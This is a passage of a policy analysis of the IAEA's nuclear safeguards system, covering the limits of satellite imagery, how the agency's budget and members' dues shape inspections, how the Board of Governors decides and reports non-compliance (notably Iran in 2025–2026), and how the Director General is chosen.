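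| Place | What the images showed | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant | Damage to the entrance buildings in March | The condition of the equipment and uranium inside |
| Pickaxe Mountain | New activity | What the tunnels are for |
| Isfahan tunnel complex | Regular traffic at an entrance | Whether uranium had left |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Nothing that identified it | Its exact location, condition and contents |

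Traffic at a tunnel is weak evidence because it has many possible causes. Suppose analysts put the chance that Iran moved uranium out of the Isfahan tunnels in a given month at 10%. Moving it would produce visible traffic 90% of the time, but guards and repair crews would produce traffic in 60% of the other months anyway. Once the analysts have seen traffic, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

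Inspectors would learn more from a month without traffic, which would lower to about 3% the chance that the uranium had been moved, but only if the satellite passed often enough to detect a lorry at night. (The percentages are invented.) In June, Grossi said the "widespread impression" was that the uranium had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That may be right, but at an ordinary fuel plant the agency would never accept an impression in place of a measurement.

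Inspectors were absent from Iraq for four years from December 1998. The agency studied satellite images in the meantime but could not tell whether Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. It wrote in its 2003 report to the Security Council that the images were "no substitute for on-site inspections". After inspectors returned, they made 237 inspections at 148 locations in less than four months and found no evidence of a revival, though the agency said it needed more time to complete its assessment.

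Images are still useful for deciding where to ask for access, contradicting a state that denies building anything, and showing damage at a site too dangerous to visit. But Iran's mission in Vienna maintains that every gram of its nuclear material is on record and under the agency's supervision, and the agency can't confirm this from images.

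## Who pays for inspection

Satellite images, flights, laboratory tests and salaries all cost money, and nearly all of the IAEA's regular income comes from its member states' dues. A government that pays a quarter of those dues might be able to stop inspection work that the inspected state has no power to stop.

### How the budget is made

The agency plans its work two years at a time. The Director General proposes a programme and a budget, and a committee of the Board examines them. The Board then recommends a version to the General Conference, which needs a two-thirds majority to approve it. If the conference rejects the budget, the budget goes back to the Board.

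For 2026 and 2027, the Secretariat asked for zero real growth, a budget that rises only with prices. Under a method states had agreed years earlier, this came to 3.8% a year. States settled instead on zero nominal growth, which kept the budget at its 2025 level in euros. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the resulting cut at €51 million over the two years. The Secretariat had found savings of €4.4 million for the same period, about 0.5% of its operating budget.

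The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million. Nuclear verification, which is almost entirely safeguards, gets €171.4 million, or 39% of the operating budget. Staff costs make up 74% of the operating budget, so a lasting shortage of money would eventually force the agency to cut staff.

Safeguards also compete for money with the agency's other work. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, wants the budget to reflect the equal importance of the agency's three main tasks, one of which is promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology. A government that wants more inspections may therefore also have to pay for more cancer clinics and crop research. The group also dislikes flat budgets. At a meeting in May 2026, it pointed out that a second year without a price adjustment meant another 3.8% reduction (G-77, 2026). The EU (2026) warned at the same meeting that repeated flat budgets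 "entail real cuts", but agreed to support the 2027 draft anyway.

### Who pays how much

Each state's dues start from its share of the UN budget. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the largest payer, the United States, at a base rate of 25% and leaves the 21 smallest at 0.001% each. It multiplies every other state's UN share by about 0.962 so that the rates add up to 100%. Germany, for example, pays 5.692% of the UN budget under the UN General Assembly's *Barème des quotes-parts pour la répartition des dépenses*, so its IAEA base rate is about 5.5%, or roughly €24 million for 2026.

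A separate formula for safeguards, called shielding, has limited what poorer states pay for inspections, with richer states making up the difference. It reflected an old grievance among developing countries, many of which had joined for help with nuclear technology and had little to inspect. States began to phase out shielding in 2006, and only the last of four groups still gets a discount. In 2026 that group pays 88% of its normal share of the €172.4 million that members owe for safeguards. For a state with a base rate of 0.1%, the discount is worth about €20,700 that year. On the current schedule, it should disappear around 2032.

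The United States and China together pay 45% of the budget, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 Korea Times column by John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two Directors General. Both countries are nuclear-weapon states with lighter safeguards, so if either wanted to influence inspections, it would more likely want to direct them at other countries than to avoid them at home. Germany and Japan pay less and have far more facilities under inspection, so they have a more ordinary reason to want fewer inspections overall.

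Governments can use money to influence inspectors in several ways, which differ in how many states they require.

| Lever | Who can use it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on growth | The large payers together, or any group with over a third of the votes | The whole agency, for a budget cycle or longer |
| Late or withheld dues | A single large payer | The whole agency, within months |
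| Money tied to a purpose | Any donor whose gift the agency accepts | One task or country |
| Free staff or equipment | Any donor whose offer the agency accepts | Skills and methods |

### A ceiling on growth

From the 1960s the main Western contributors discussed the cost of international organisations in a body called the Geneva Group. In the 1980s the group began to press for zero real growth in budgets across the UN system, regardless of what each organisation did. The IAEA's budget stayed under that ceiling from the mid-1980s until 2003, a period that included the searches in Iraq, the dispute with North Korea and the drafting of the Additional Protocol. In 2003, the year after the world learned of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, states agreed to a substantial increase for safeguards. The United States, which had long supported the ceiling, argued for the increase.

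A ceiling looks harmless in any single year. Suppose the agency spends €150 million a year on 1,000 facilities, or €150,000 on each, and the number of facilities grows by 2% a year. After 15 years there are

1,000 × 1.02¹⁵ ≈ 1,346 facilities.

| Budget over the 15 years | Money per facility, at today's prices | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with facilities and prices | €150,000 | None |
| Zero real growth | about €111,000 | −26% |
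| Zero nominal growth, with prices rising 2% a year | about €83,000 | −45% |

If funding translated directly into visits, a facility that used to get four a year would get three under zero real growth and just over two under zero nominal growth, without anyone having decided to inspect that facility less.

The agency can offset some of this. Cameras that send data to Vienna save journeys, and the lighter routine for states with the broader conclusion has cut visits to many reactors. But under zero real growth, inspectors would have to become 2% more productive every year to keep up. Factories have managed that for decades by buying better machines, but it's harder for an organisation that spends three-quarters of its money on people, some of whom have to travel to plants to count fuel rods.

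The budget ceiling probably harms the search for undeclared sites most. Safeguards agreements oblige the agency to verify declared material, and its internal standards set how often. No agreement fixes how many analysts should read procurement records, so a manager short of money can more easily leave one of those posts empty.

### Late and withheld dues

A state's dues become payable at the start of the year or 30 days after it receives the bill, whichever is later. The IAEA can't seize the money from a government that doesn't pay.

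In September 1982, the year after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, the General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation in the agency and its payments to it. It returned in 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel could still take part as a full member.

The suspension got the United States the assurance it wanted, so withholding money can work. The United States was disputing who could attend the conference, not trying to change an inspection, but the suspension put inspections at risk along with the rest of the agency's work.

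Recent payment problems have been less dramatic but more frequent. In 2023 members owed over €200 million, and Grossi told the Board that without payment "we will grind to a halt" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*). He said that 44% of members, including the major donors, were in arrears (Nuclear Engineering International). Enough money came in during 2024 to end that crisis.

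The cash shortage returned in 2025. In November Grossi reported that it was serious and caused by late payment, and the EU (2025) replied that all its members had paid in full. According to the EU (2026), the 2025 accounts showed €124.2 million in unpaid dues, which is more than a quarter of a year's assessment. The agency had also spent 99.8% of its regular budget that year, so it had almost nothing left over.

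In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) says that more than half of the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors. Carlson and Tilemann report that Grossi also warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. They name the United States and China as increasingly late payers. In early September they still described the crisis as ongoing, although the agency did not shut down in August and had inspectors at Bushehr in September and October.

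A cash shortage can harm inspections in some of the same ways a hostile government can. If a camera goes unserviced because the agency can't pay for the flight, the recording has a gap, even though the state may have done nothing wrong. Carlson and Tilemann also point to the cost of rescheduling planned work, some of which the agency never carries out.

The only penalty for not paying is weak. A member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' dues, which for the United States is about €220 million. The United States can therefore owe nearly half of the agency's annual income and still vote. The Secretariat wants to enlarge the agency's reserve, the Working Capital Fund, and the EU supports raising it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. That would cover one month of the budget, while a missed annual payment from the United States leaves a three-month shortfall.

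### Money tied to a purpose

States can also pay more than they owe, often for a specific purpose. The agency now plans its work around these extrabudgetary contributions, and its budget lists activities it wants to carry out but can't pay for from dues.

| 2026, operating costs | From the regular budget | Needs voluntary money |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification | €171.4 million | €40.2 million |
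| Nuclear security (protection against theft and sabotage) | €7.3 million | €43.0 million |
| Whole agency | €436.1 million | €159.4 million |

Member states' dues cover about four-fifths of what the IAEA says it needs for verification, but only about a seventh of what it needs for nuclear security. Inspectors are therefore much better protected from donors' influence than staff who advise on physical security.

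Iran is the clearest case of donors paying for verification in one country. In August 2015 the Board authorised monitoring of the nuclear deal "subject to the availability of funds". The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated the cost of this monitoring and of Iran's Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from extrabudgetary contributions. By the end of August 2025, donors had pledged enough to last until the end of January 2026.

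Donors paid 44% of the cost of some of the most politically important monitoring in the world, and they promised the money only a few months ahead. If they had stopped, the agency would have had to end some of the work or take money from inspections in other countries. Instead, Iran stopped the monitoring, most of it in 2021, while donors were still willing to pay. The €10.4 million did not include the ordinary inspections under Iran's safeguards agreement.

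Some governments make large voluntary contributions to the IAEA. *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a US budget document published by OpenOMB, lists $95 million for the agency in an account for voluntary contributions. That is not much less than the United States owes in regular dues. Unlike the dues, it is a choice the US government makes each year.

### Free experts and equipment

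More than 20 states and the European Commission also run support programmes for safeguards. They may develop a new detector, train inspectors at a working plant or analyse samples. They may also supply cost-free experts, specialists who work in the Secretariat for a few years at their government's expense. The American programme, the oldest, dates from 1977.

The agency could hardly do without this help. Few people know how to measure plutonium inside a reprocessing plant, and most of them work for governments or companies in a handful of countries. The agency also has little money of its own for research because its budget is flat.

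Donors decide which skills and tools to offer. A state that worries about secret enrichment is more likely to lend an expert on centrifuges than one on reactor fuel, and over the years the agency may become better at finding whatever its donors fear most. Tariq Rauf made a similar complaint about the American laboratories that funded work on the state-level approach. Borrowed experts may also think about the job they will return to at home, although they are subject to the same loyalty rules as other staff.

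Equipment raises another problem, because the people who designed a seal probably know best how to open it without leaving a mark. This matters little if they work for the United States, which has no need to divert civilian uranium, but more if they work for Germany, Japan or South Korea, which run support programmes and are also under full safeguards. The agency can reduce the risk by asking a laboratory in another country to try to defeat each device before inspectors use it.

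### Have payers steered inspections?

There is good evidence that the governments that pay for inspections limited total spending, but little evidence that they influenced particular inspections. The spending ceiling applied to every country's inspections. The American suspension of 1982 was over Israel's seat, not over an inspection. No well-documented case is known in which a government used its dues to stop an inspection or soften a finding.

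Such threats would be made in private, so their absence from the public record proves little. The dispute over Iraq in 2002 and 2003 is better evidence, because the largest payer badly wanted a particular report and didn't get it. Carlson and Tilemann call late payment "bullying behaviour", but they describe undue influence on the agency's priorities as a risk and give no example. Tilemann worked in the Director General's office and would have been well placed to hear of one, though he might not feel free to publish it.

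Governments come closest to steering the agency when they cap its regular budget and also give money tied to particular programmes. According to the same source, some governments held down the regular budget regardless of real costs, then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. Doing both gives a government more say over the agency's priorities than its single vote would. It can hold back inspections it dislikes without opposing them, by leaving them to a regular budget that can't grow.

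This kind of influence is expensive, however. If the United States wants €4 million more of monitoring in one country, it can pay the full amount itself or persuade other members to put the work in the regular budget, where they would pay about €3 million of it. The Secretariat still decides how inspectors carry out the work, so a donor can pay for extra visits to a plant but cannot choose what the inspectors find.

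### The case for a tight budget

The large payers have a serious argument for restraint. Every member has one vote in the General Conference, but the 21 states at the minimum rate each pay at most about €4,400 a year, while the United States pays about €110 million. Without restraint, a two-thirds majority that pays very little could vote for programmes that other states would pay for. Governments also have to justify the spending to their taxpayers, and an agency whose income rose automatically would have less reason to drop work that no longer served a purpose.

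Budget pressure seems to have produced some spending discipline. The Secretariat caps staff costs at 75% of its operating budget and looks for savings in each budget cycle. Its external auditor, India's Comptroller and Auditor General, gave the 2025 accounts a clean opinion. That opinion shows only that the agency spent its money properly, so it may still have had too little.

These arguments support scrutiny of the budget much more strongly than a fixed ceiling. If the agency wastes money on travel, states can cut travel. A rule that holds every organisation to last year's figure ignores both waste and how many plants have opened since. The safeguards budget should be compared with the amount of material and number of facilities that inspectors have to cover. States could let the budget rise and fall with that workload, less a yearly efficiency target that they would have to defend.

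The arguments don't justify late payment. A state that wants a smaller budget can argue for one at the Board, where other states can respond and the agency can plan around the result. If it pays late instead, it cuts the budget on its own after everyone has voted, and the agency may have only about two months' notice of how much it can spend.

Grossi has shown some sympathy for governments that withhold money. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* reports that in August 2026, while he was running for UN Secretary-General, he said of American arrears to the UN that he did not find withholding "illogical". He also said that dues are an obligation that states should meet. He was talking about the UN, where the United States owes far more, but officials in Washington could easily apply his remark about withholding to the IAEA.

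## Who decides that a state has broken its agreement

Inspectors can report that uranium is missing or that a state has locked them out, but the 35 governments on the IAEA's Board of Governors decide whether this counts as breaking the agreement. Any serious penalty then depends on the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors make the technical finding and must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must immediately pass the report to the Board. The Board judges whether non-compliance has occurred and, if so, calls on the state to remedy it without delay. The Board must also report the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

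The Secretariat usually describes what a state has done and leaves the Board to decide whether to call it "non-compliance". Grossi came close to using the term in September 2026, when he called the lack of access in Iran a matter of "compliance with the NPT Safeguards Agreement".

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive agreements, adds to these powers. Under paragraph 18, the Board can call on a state to take an action without delay if it decides the action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that the state has diverted nothing, even if the state has started a formal dispute. Under paragraph 19, the Board "may" report a state to the Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", but it must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. A state can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but not a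 finding under paragraph 19.

The Board doesn't have to prove that a state diverted nuclear material. VCDNP (2022) explains that definitive proof is likely to be hard to get, and that refusing to cooperate can itself be non-compliance. Without this rule, a state could avoid a finding by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

### May the Board put off its report?

Article XII.C sets no deadline for the Board's report. In September 2026 France, Germany, Britain and the United States told the Board that it had a "mandatory obligation" to report a finding of non-compliance. Their statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), says the Board had "deferred" this obligation several times since June 2025.

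The word "shall" supports their view that the Board must report, but it doesn't settle when. The drafters wrote "thereupon" for the Director General and "forthwith" for the state's remedy, but used neither word for the Board's report. That suggests the Board has some time. It can't have unlimited time, because it could then avoid reporting altogether.

The Board's own practice suggests that it must report a state it has found in breach, since its resolutions on Iran cite Article XII.C directly and treat the report as required. A defender of wider discretion could cite paragraph 19, which says only that the Board "may" report, but that paragraph deals with a state the agency cannot verify, not one already found in breach. The defender could also reasonably argue that Article XII.C refers to "recipient" states because its drafters were thinking of material supplied through the agency. NPT parties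 would then come under Article XII.C only through paragraph 19, and the Board could always choose whether to report.

An older IAEA booklet describes the Board informing the Security Council after "satisfying themselves that there was a case to answer". This wording allows the Board time to decide whether a breach occurred, but doesn't support delaying the report once it has decided.

The Board can avoid the duty to report non-compliance by never voting that it has occurred, and Article XII.C sets no deadline for that judgement. Article III.B.4 of the Statute separately requires the agency to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence, but somebody still has to decide that such a question exists.

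### The 35 seats and the voting rule

The outgoing Board fills 13 seats by a formula in the IAEA's Statute. It picks the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has none of the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member. The ten have long come from five regions, so this adds three states. All 13 serve for one year, but the Board can pick them again every year.

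The General Conference elects the other 22 for two years, with a fixed share for each region:

| Region | Elected seats |
|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 |
| Western Europe | 4 |
| Africa | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |
| Far East | 1 |
| Shared among several regions | 2 |

Half of the Board's elected members leave each autumn, so a resolution that fails in September might pass in November. Governments have fought over these seats since the 1950s. VCDNP (2026), a history of the Board's composition, calls the second enlargement a "Hornet's Nest".

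Under Article VI.E of the Statute, the Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget and can extend that requirement to other kinds of question, but it decides most other questions by a simple majority of members present and voting. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, claims instead that a resolution needs two-thirds of the 35 members. That would be 24 votes, and the resolution it describes passed with 23.

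Abstentions don't count as votes. When the Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011, 17 members voted in favour, 6 voted against and 11 abstained. The resolution would have failed if abstentions had counted, because 17 is only half of 34. At least 24 members have to be present, but if 20 of those 24 abstained, a vote of three to one would be enough to find a state in non-compliance.

No state has a veto on the Board, though a state can lose its vote by not paying its dues. Newsday (2026) reported that one member could not vote on Iran in June 2026 because it was behind on its dues, and the Associated Press reported the same of one member in September.

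### Nine cases

The Board's record since 1991 includes seven findings of non-compliance and two cases in which it discussed unreported nuclear work but made no finding. Votes are listed in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Case | Breach | Vote on the finding | Time to referral | Result at the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Secret enrichment programme | Large majority | None | Condemned Iraq; sanctions were already in place |
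| Romania, 1992 | Tiny amount of plutonium, separated under Ceaușescu | No vote | None; for information only | No action |
| North Korea, 1993 | Undeclared plutonium suspected; inspectors refused | 28–2–4 | None | Invited it to comply; sanctions only from 2006 |
| Libya, 2004 | Secret weapons programme, which it gave up | No vote | None; for information only | Welcomed its decision to disarm |
| South Korea, 2004 | Unreported enrichment and plutonium experiments | No finding | – | – |
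| Egypt, 2005 | Unreported experiments with uranium and thorium | No finding | – | – |
| Iran, 2005 | Secret nuclear work over many years | 22–1–12 | Four months | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, 2011 | Undeclared reactor | 17–6–11 | None | No action |
| Iran, 2025 | Failure to explain undeclared nuclear material | 19–3–11 | 15 months | No new measures |

How serious the breach was explains most of the findings. The Board found against every state that had hidden a large programme or a reactor. The South Korean experiments were much smaller. They involved about 0.7 g of plutonium and 200 mg of enriched uranium, though some of the uranium was enriched to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern and noted that South Korea had cooperated, but it made no finding of non-compliance.

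Romania doesn't fit this pattern, because its breach was no bigger than South Korea's and its new government had reported the work itself. The dictator responsible was dead, so a finding against Romania embarrassed nobody in office. South Korea was a close American ally whose government campaigned against a referral. It is hard to prove that South Korea's allies protected it, but neither the seriousness of the breaches nor the countries' cooperation explains why the Board treated the two differently. Libya also cooperated fully, and the Board still reported it to the Security Council, though in gentler terms because of that cooperation.

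Alliances are much better at explaining what happens after a finding. The two Iranian cases are the best test of this because they involve the same country. Russia and China abstained on the finding in September 2005. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* reports that European governments first wanted an immediate referral but dropped the idea to win support. They also gave up a deadline for the next report on Iran because they feared losing votes. The Board promised to settle the "timing and content" of its report later, a promise that an American official called an "open legal question".

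On 4 February 2006 Russia and China voted for the referral, which passed by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. By December the Security Council had unanimously imposed sanctions. In 2026 both governments voted against a referral. The agency had by then lost track of enough uranium for about ten bombs, so Iran's breach was hardly less serious than in 2006. But Iran's relationship with Moscow and Beijing had changed, and so had theirs with Washington.

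### Iran from the finding to the referral

On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began its attack, the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material were non-compliance. It left the "timing and content" of its report for later, as it had in 2005. The four Western sponsors attribute the delay to a shared wish to give Iran time to change course. The Board made no report at its meetings of September 2025 and March 2026, and adopted two further resolutions before making one.

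| Date | For | Against | Abstained | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found non-compliance |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded information on Iran's uranium; renewed Grossi's mandate to report under the restored UN resolutions |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Repeated the finding and listed urgent steps |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

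The Board's membership didn't change between November 2025 and September 2026, so the same governments cast the last three votes. China, Niger and Russia voted against all three resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association and later reports. Support rose by four and abstentions fell by four, so waiting persuaded some of the governments that had abstained, though it did not persuade Iran.

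In June 2026 the Board also widened its legal basis, so that it could rely on the agency's present inability to verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, as well as on the old breach. In a resolution published by the IAEA, the Board repeated that the agency could not verify this and cited Article 19 of Iran's agreement, which follows paragraph 19 of the model. It also used the language of paragraph 18, calling certain steps "essential and urgent", including giving the agency full information on Iran's nuclear material and access to check it.

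Iran had threatened to retaliate if the Board reported it, but its first reaction to the vote did not mention retaliation (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Inspectors returned to Bushehr that autumn, but Iran still kept them out everywhere else, so their return does not show that the referral worked.

### The sponsors' duty and Iran's replies

The sponsors called the September resolution "technical and balanced" and said its only purpose was to fulfill the Board's duty. But they also said it was time to hold Iran to account, which is a political aim, and they had sponsored the earlier resolutions that postponed the report. If the duty was as strict as they claimed, they had helped the Board neglect it for 15 months. This makes their account of the timing less convincing, but it doesn't make the report unlawful.

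Iran denies that there was anything to report. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that the American and Israeli attacks caused the supposed violations, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). This could be a defence for the missing inspections, but not for the original finding, which the Board made before the attacks began and which concerned events since 2019. Baghaei also objected to talk of an international consensus, because about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support. He is right that there was no consensus, but the rules require only a majority.

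Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement on the day of the vote that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). But treating the matter as purely technical would not have helped Iran, because Grossi's technical reports were highly critical of it, while its allies could vote on the Board.

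In November, Iran's mission in Vienna called the Board's findings "ultra vires", meaning beyond its legal powers, according to Mehr News' *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG's "flawed resolutions"*. That claim is weak because Article XII.C gives the Board the power to make such findings. The mission's other complaint, that the Board "embraces the aggressor as a member", is stronger. The United States bombed Iranian facilities, then sponsored and voted for the resolution that blamed Iran for keeping inspectors out of them. A court would probably exclude a judge in that position, but the Statute does not stop a government from voting.

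The resolution would still have passed, by 22 votes to 3, without the American vote. If none of the four sponsors had voted, the count would have been 19 to 3. Washington could also have pressed other governments to vote its way, which these counts would not show.

### What the Security Council has done since

Russia and China had failed to stop the referral in Vienna, but they could still use their vetoes to block action in the Security Council. The day after the referral, both opposed a push to revive the Council's committee on Iran sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

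On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended the panel of experts on the Iran sanctions for another year. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained. The veto ended a panel that had not been working. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), the two countries had rejected eight candidates for it in April, and the sanctions committee still had no chair. Britain insisted that the sanctions themselves remained binding.

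A Security Council veto obliges the General Assembly to hold a debate, though the Assembly can't override the veto. The debate took place on 1 October. China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

The Council finally heard Grossi on 27 October. Russia and China voted against holding the discussion, but vetoes don't apply to procedural votes, and the agenda passed 11 to 2, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Grossi again asked for access. Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, accused the Council of shielding the aggressor and criticising the victim, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*.

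Russia argues on legal grounds that the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports Russia's claim that the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal expired in October 2025 and that the agenda item expired with it. Western governments reply that they had already restored the older sanctions by then. Whoever is right about those sanctions, Russia's argument doesn't invalidate the referral, because the Board sent a new report under the Statute and the Council can take up a new report whether or not an old resolution has expired.

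The legal point makes little practical difference while Russia and China support Iran's conditions. In November the three countries said in a joint statement that inspections could fully resume only once attacks and threats ended and there were credible assurances against new ones, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*, from Al-Manar, a Hezbollah-run channel in Lebanon. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026), published on the day of the vote, quotes Ali Vaez, an Iran specialist at the International Crisis Group, calling the referral "an exercise in futility".

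### Proposals for automatic steps

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's Department of Safeguards from 1999 to 2005, has long argued that the Security Council should agree on its response before it knows which state will be in breach. He proposed a binding resolution that names no country. If the agency found a state in non-compliance, the resolution would automatically give inspectors wider access in that state until they had resolved the outstanding questions. It would also require the state to suspend its most sensitive work, such as enrichment. Goldschmidt also criticised the lenient treatment of South Korea and Egypt as a bad precedent.

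Governments might find it easier to accept a general rule than to punish an ally. But permanent members of the Security Council could veto the rule, and they can guess which of their allies it might affect. Goldschmidt's rule would also still depend on a finding of non-compliance, which the Board makes by vote. If that vote brought automatic consequences, some members would be more reluctant to find any state non-compliant, and the Board might treat more cases as it treated South Korea's.

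A stricter system could send the Director General's report of any serious breach to the Security Council after 90 days unless a majority of the Board voted to stop it. Under that rule, Grossi's critical report on Iran of 31 May 2025 would have become a formal referral on 29 August that year, more than a year before the actual referral. A state's friends would need a majority to protect it and could no longer rely on delay.

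Critics usually object that automatic referral removes diplomacy, and there is some evidence for this. While European governments held off on a referral between 2003 and 2005, Iran applied the Additional Protocol and suspended enrichment for a time. It stopped applying the protocol after the referral of February 2006. A referral on 29 August 2025 would have come 11 days before Grossi and Iran signed the Cairo agreement on inspections, and might have prevented it. The agreement achieved little, but inspectors could enter some undamaged sites for a few months.

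The 2026 deferrals are much harder to defend on these grounds. The sponsors admit that their patience did not improve cooperation. A threat of referral also gives negotiators little to bargain with if everyone expects the Council to do nothing.

A less obvious objection is that taking the judgement away from governments could expose the inspectorate to more pressure from them. If the Director General's wording could trigger sanctions by itself, governments would have far more reason to lobby over it, and a Director General who wanted another term might soften it. At present, the Director General can describe what inspectors found and leave the accusation to the Board.

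It would be safer to automate reporting and the timetable, and leave penalties to the Council. The Council already receives Grossi's regular reports on Iran. For every serious case, the Director General could set out which obligations the state had failed to meet, and the Board would then have six months to confirm a breach, reject it or defer. Members would have to vote publicly, on the record, and give reasons. If the Board deferred, it would have to vote again every six months. Members now vote behind closed doors, and journalists learn the count from diplomats. Under the new rules, South Korea's supporters could still have voted against finding it in breach in 2004, but they would have had to explain why Romania had deserved such a finding.

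## How the Director General and the staff are chosen

The Director General writes the reports that the Board votes on, and the same Board decides whether he gets another term. It must also approve the people he hires as inspectors.

### Two approvals for one inspector

An inspector's appointment to the agency's staff is separate from her designation for a particular state. If Iran refuses her designation, she can't work in Iran but keeps her job in Vienna.

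A 1960 proposal would have let inspected and supplier states place their own inspectors on a team and required the Board to approve the inspection staff. A rival proposal, recorded in the IAEA's memorandum of that year, would have let only the agency's regular officials serve as inspectors. Under the first proposal, a team visiting a French-built reactor in Iraq might have included one inspector chosen by Iraq and another by France.

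Inspectors chosen by governments can work well if those governments distrust each other. Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have run a joint inspectorate in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. But an inspected state and its reactor supplier may both want a report that finds no violations, since the supplier hopes to sell another reactor.

The Board's decision of 29 June 1961 combined parts of each proposal. Inspectors would be staff officials, and the Director General would appoint them after the Board approved the applications he recommended. According to the IAEA, this procedure covered the Inspector General and every professional-grade officer in the Division of Inspection. The Board can therefore reject a candidate but can't put one forward. Its vote gives governments little influence over an inspector's findings because it takes place before she has inspected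 anything. However, a single state can withdraw her designation after reading her report.

### Twenty-four votes

The IAEA's Statute doesn't limit how many four-year terms a Director General may serve or set a special majority for the Board's choice, but the Board's own rules require two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 35 members vote, a candidate needs 24 votes, so 12 governments can block anyone. If one member abstains, the threshold falls to

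34 × 2/3 ≈ 22.7, or 23 votes.

Yukiya Amano won this way in July 2009, with 23 votes for, 11 against and one abstention. The IAEA's *Approval of the Appointment of the Director General* (2013) records that the Board appointed him and the General Conference approved the appointment, although NTI (2021) suggests that the choice passed to the conference after an earlier, indecisive vote.

| Director General | Country | In office | Terms |
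|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Cole | United States | 1957–1961 | 1 |
| Sigvard Eklund | Sweden | 1961–1981 | 5 |
| Hans Blix | Sweden | 1981–1997 | 4 |
| Mohamed ElBaradei | Egypt | 1997–2009 | 3 |
| Yukiya Amano | Japan | 2009–2019 | 3 (he died during the third) |
| Rafael Grossi | Argentina | Since 2019 | 2 so far |

After Cole, an American, members wanted someone from a neutral country because of the Cold War, according to InDepthNews. Every Director General since has served more than one term. The Board reappointed Amano in 2013 and 2017 by acclamation, meaning without counting votes. In 2019 Grossi won 24 votes in a secret ballot, the minimum needed, but the Board then appointed him by acclamation too, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints its sixth director general*. This display of unity makes it hard for outsiders to learn what governments asked for in return for their support.

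### ElBaradei's third term

A Director General who has offended only one government should be fairly safe, since that government needs 11 others to block him. The United States tested this in 2004 and 2005, when it tried to deny ElBaradei a third term. He had exposed the Niger letters as forgeries before the invasion of Iraq, and he was more cautious about Iran than Washington wanted.

The official US reason for opposing a third term for ElBaradei was that the main contributors to UN bodies favoured a two-term limit. This looks like a pretext, since Eklund and Blix had both served more than two terms. The Washington Post reported in December 2004 that the American government had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for grounds to remove him. People who had read the transcripts told the newspaper that the transcripts contained no evidence of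 misconduct.

No rival candidate had come forward by the end of 2004, and few governments supported the American objection. The Board planned to appoint a Director General by June 2005, according to the IAEA (2005). On 9 June ElBaradei met Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice in Washington. The United States dropped its objection, and the Board reappointed him on 13 June.

There is strong evidence that a government tried to remove a Director General whose work it disliked, but much less that the attempt influenced him. The Board, not ElBaradei, found Iran in non-compliance that September, and he had already reported the underlying failures in 2003 and 2004, so the finding is weak evidence that he had promised Rice a tougher line.

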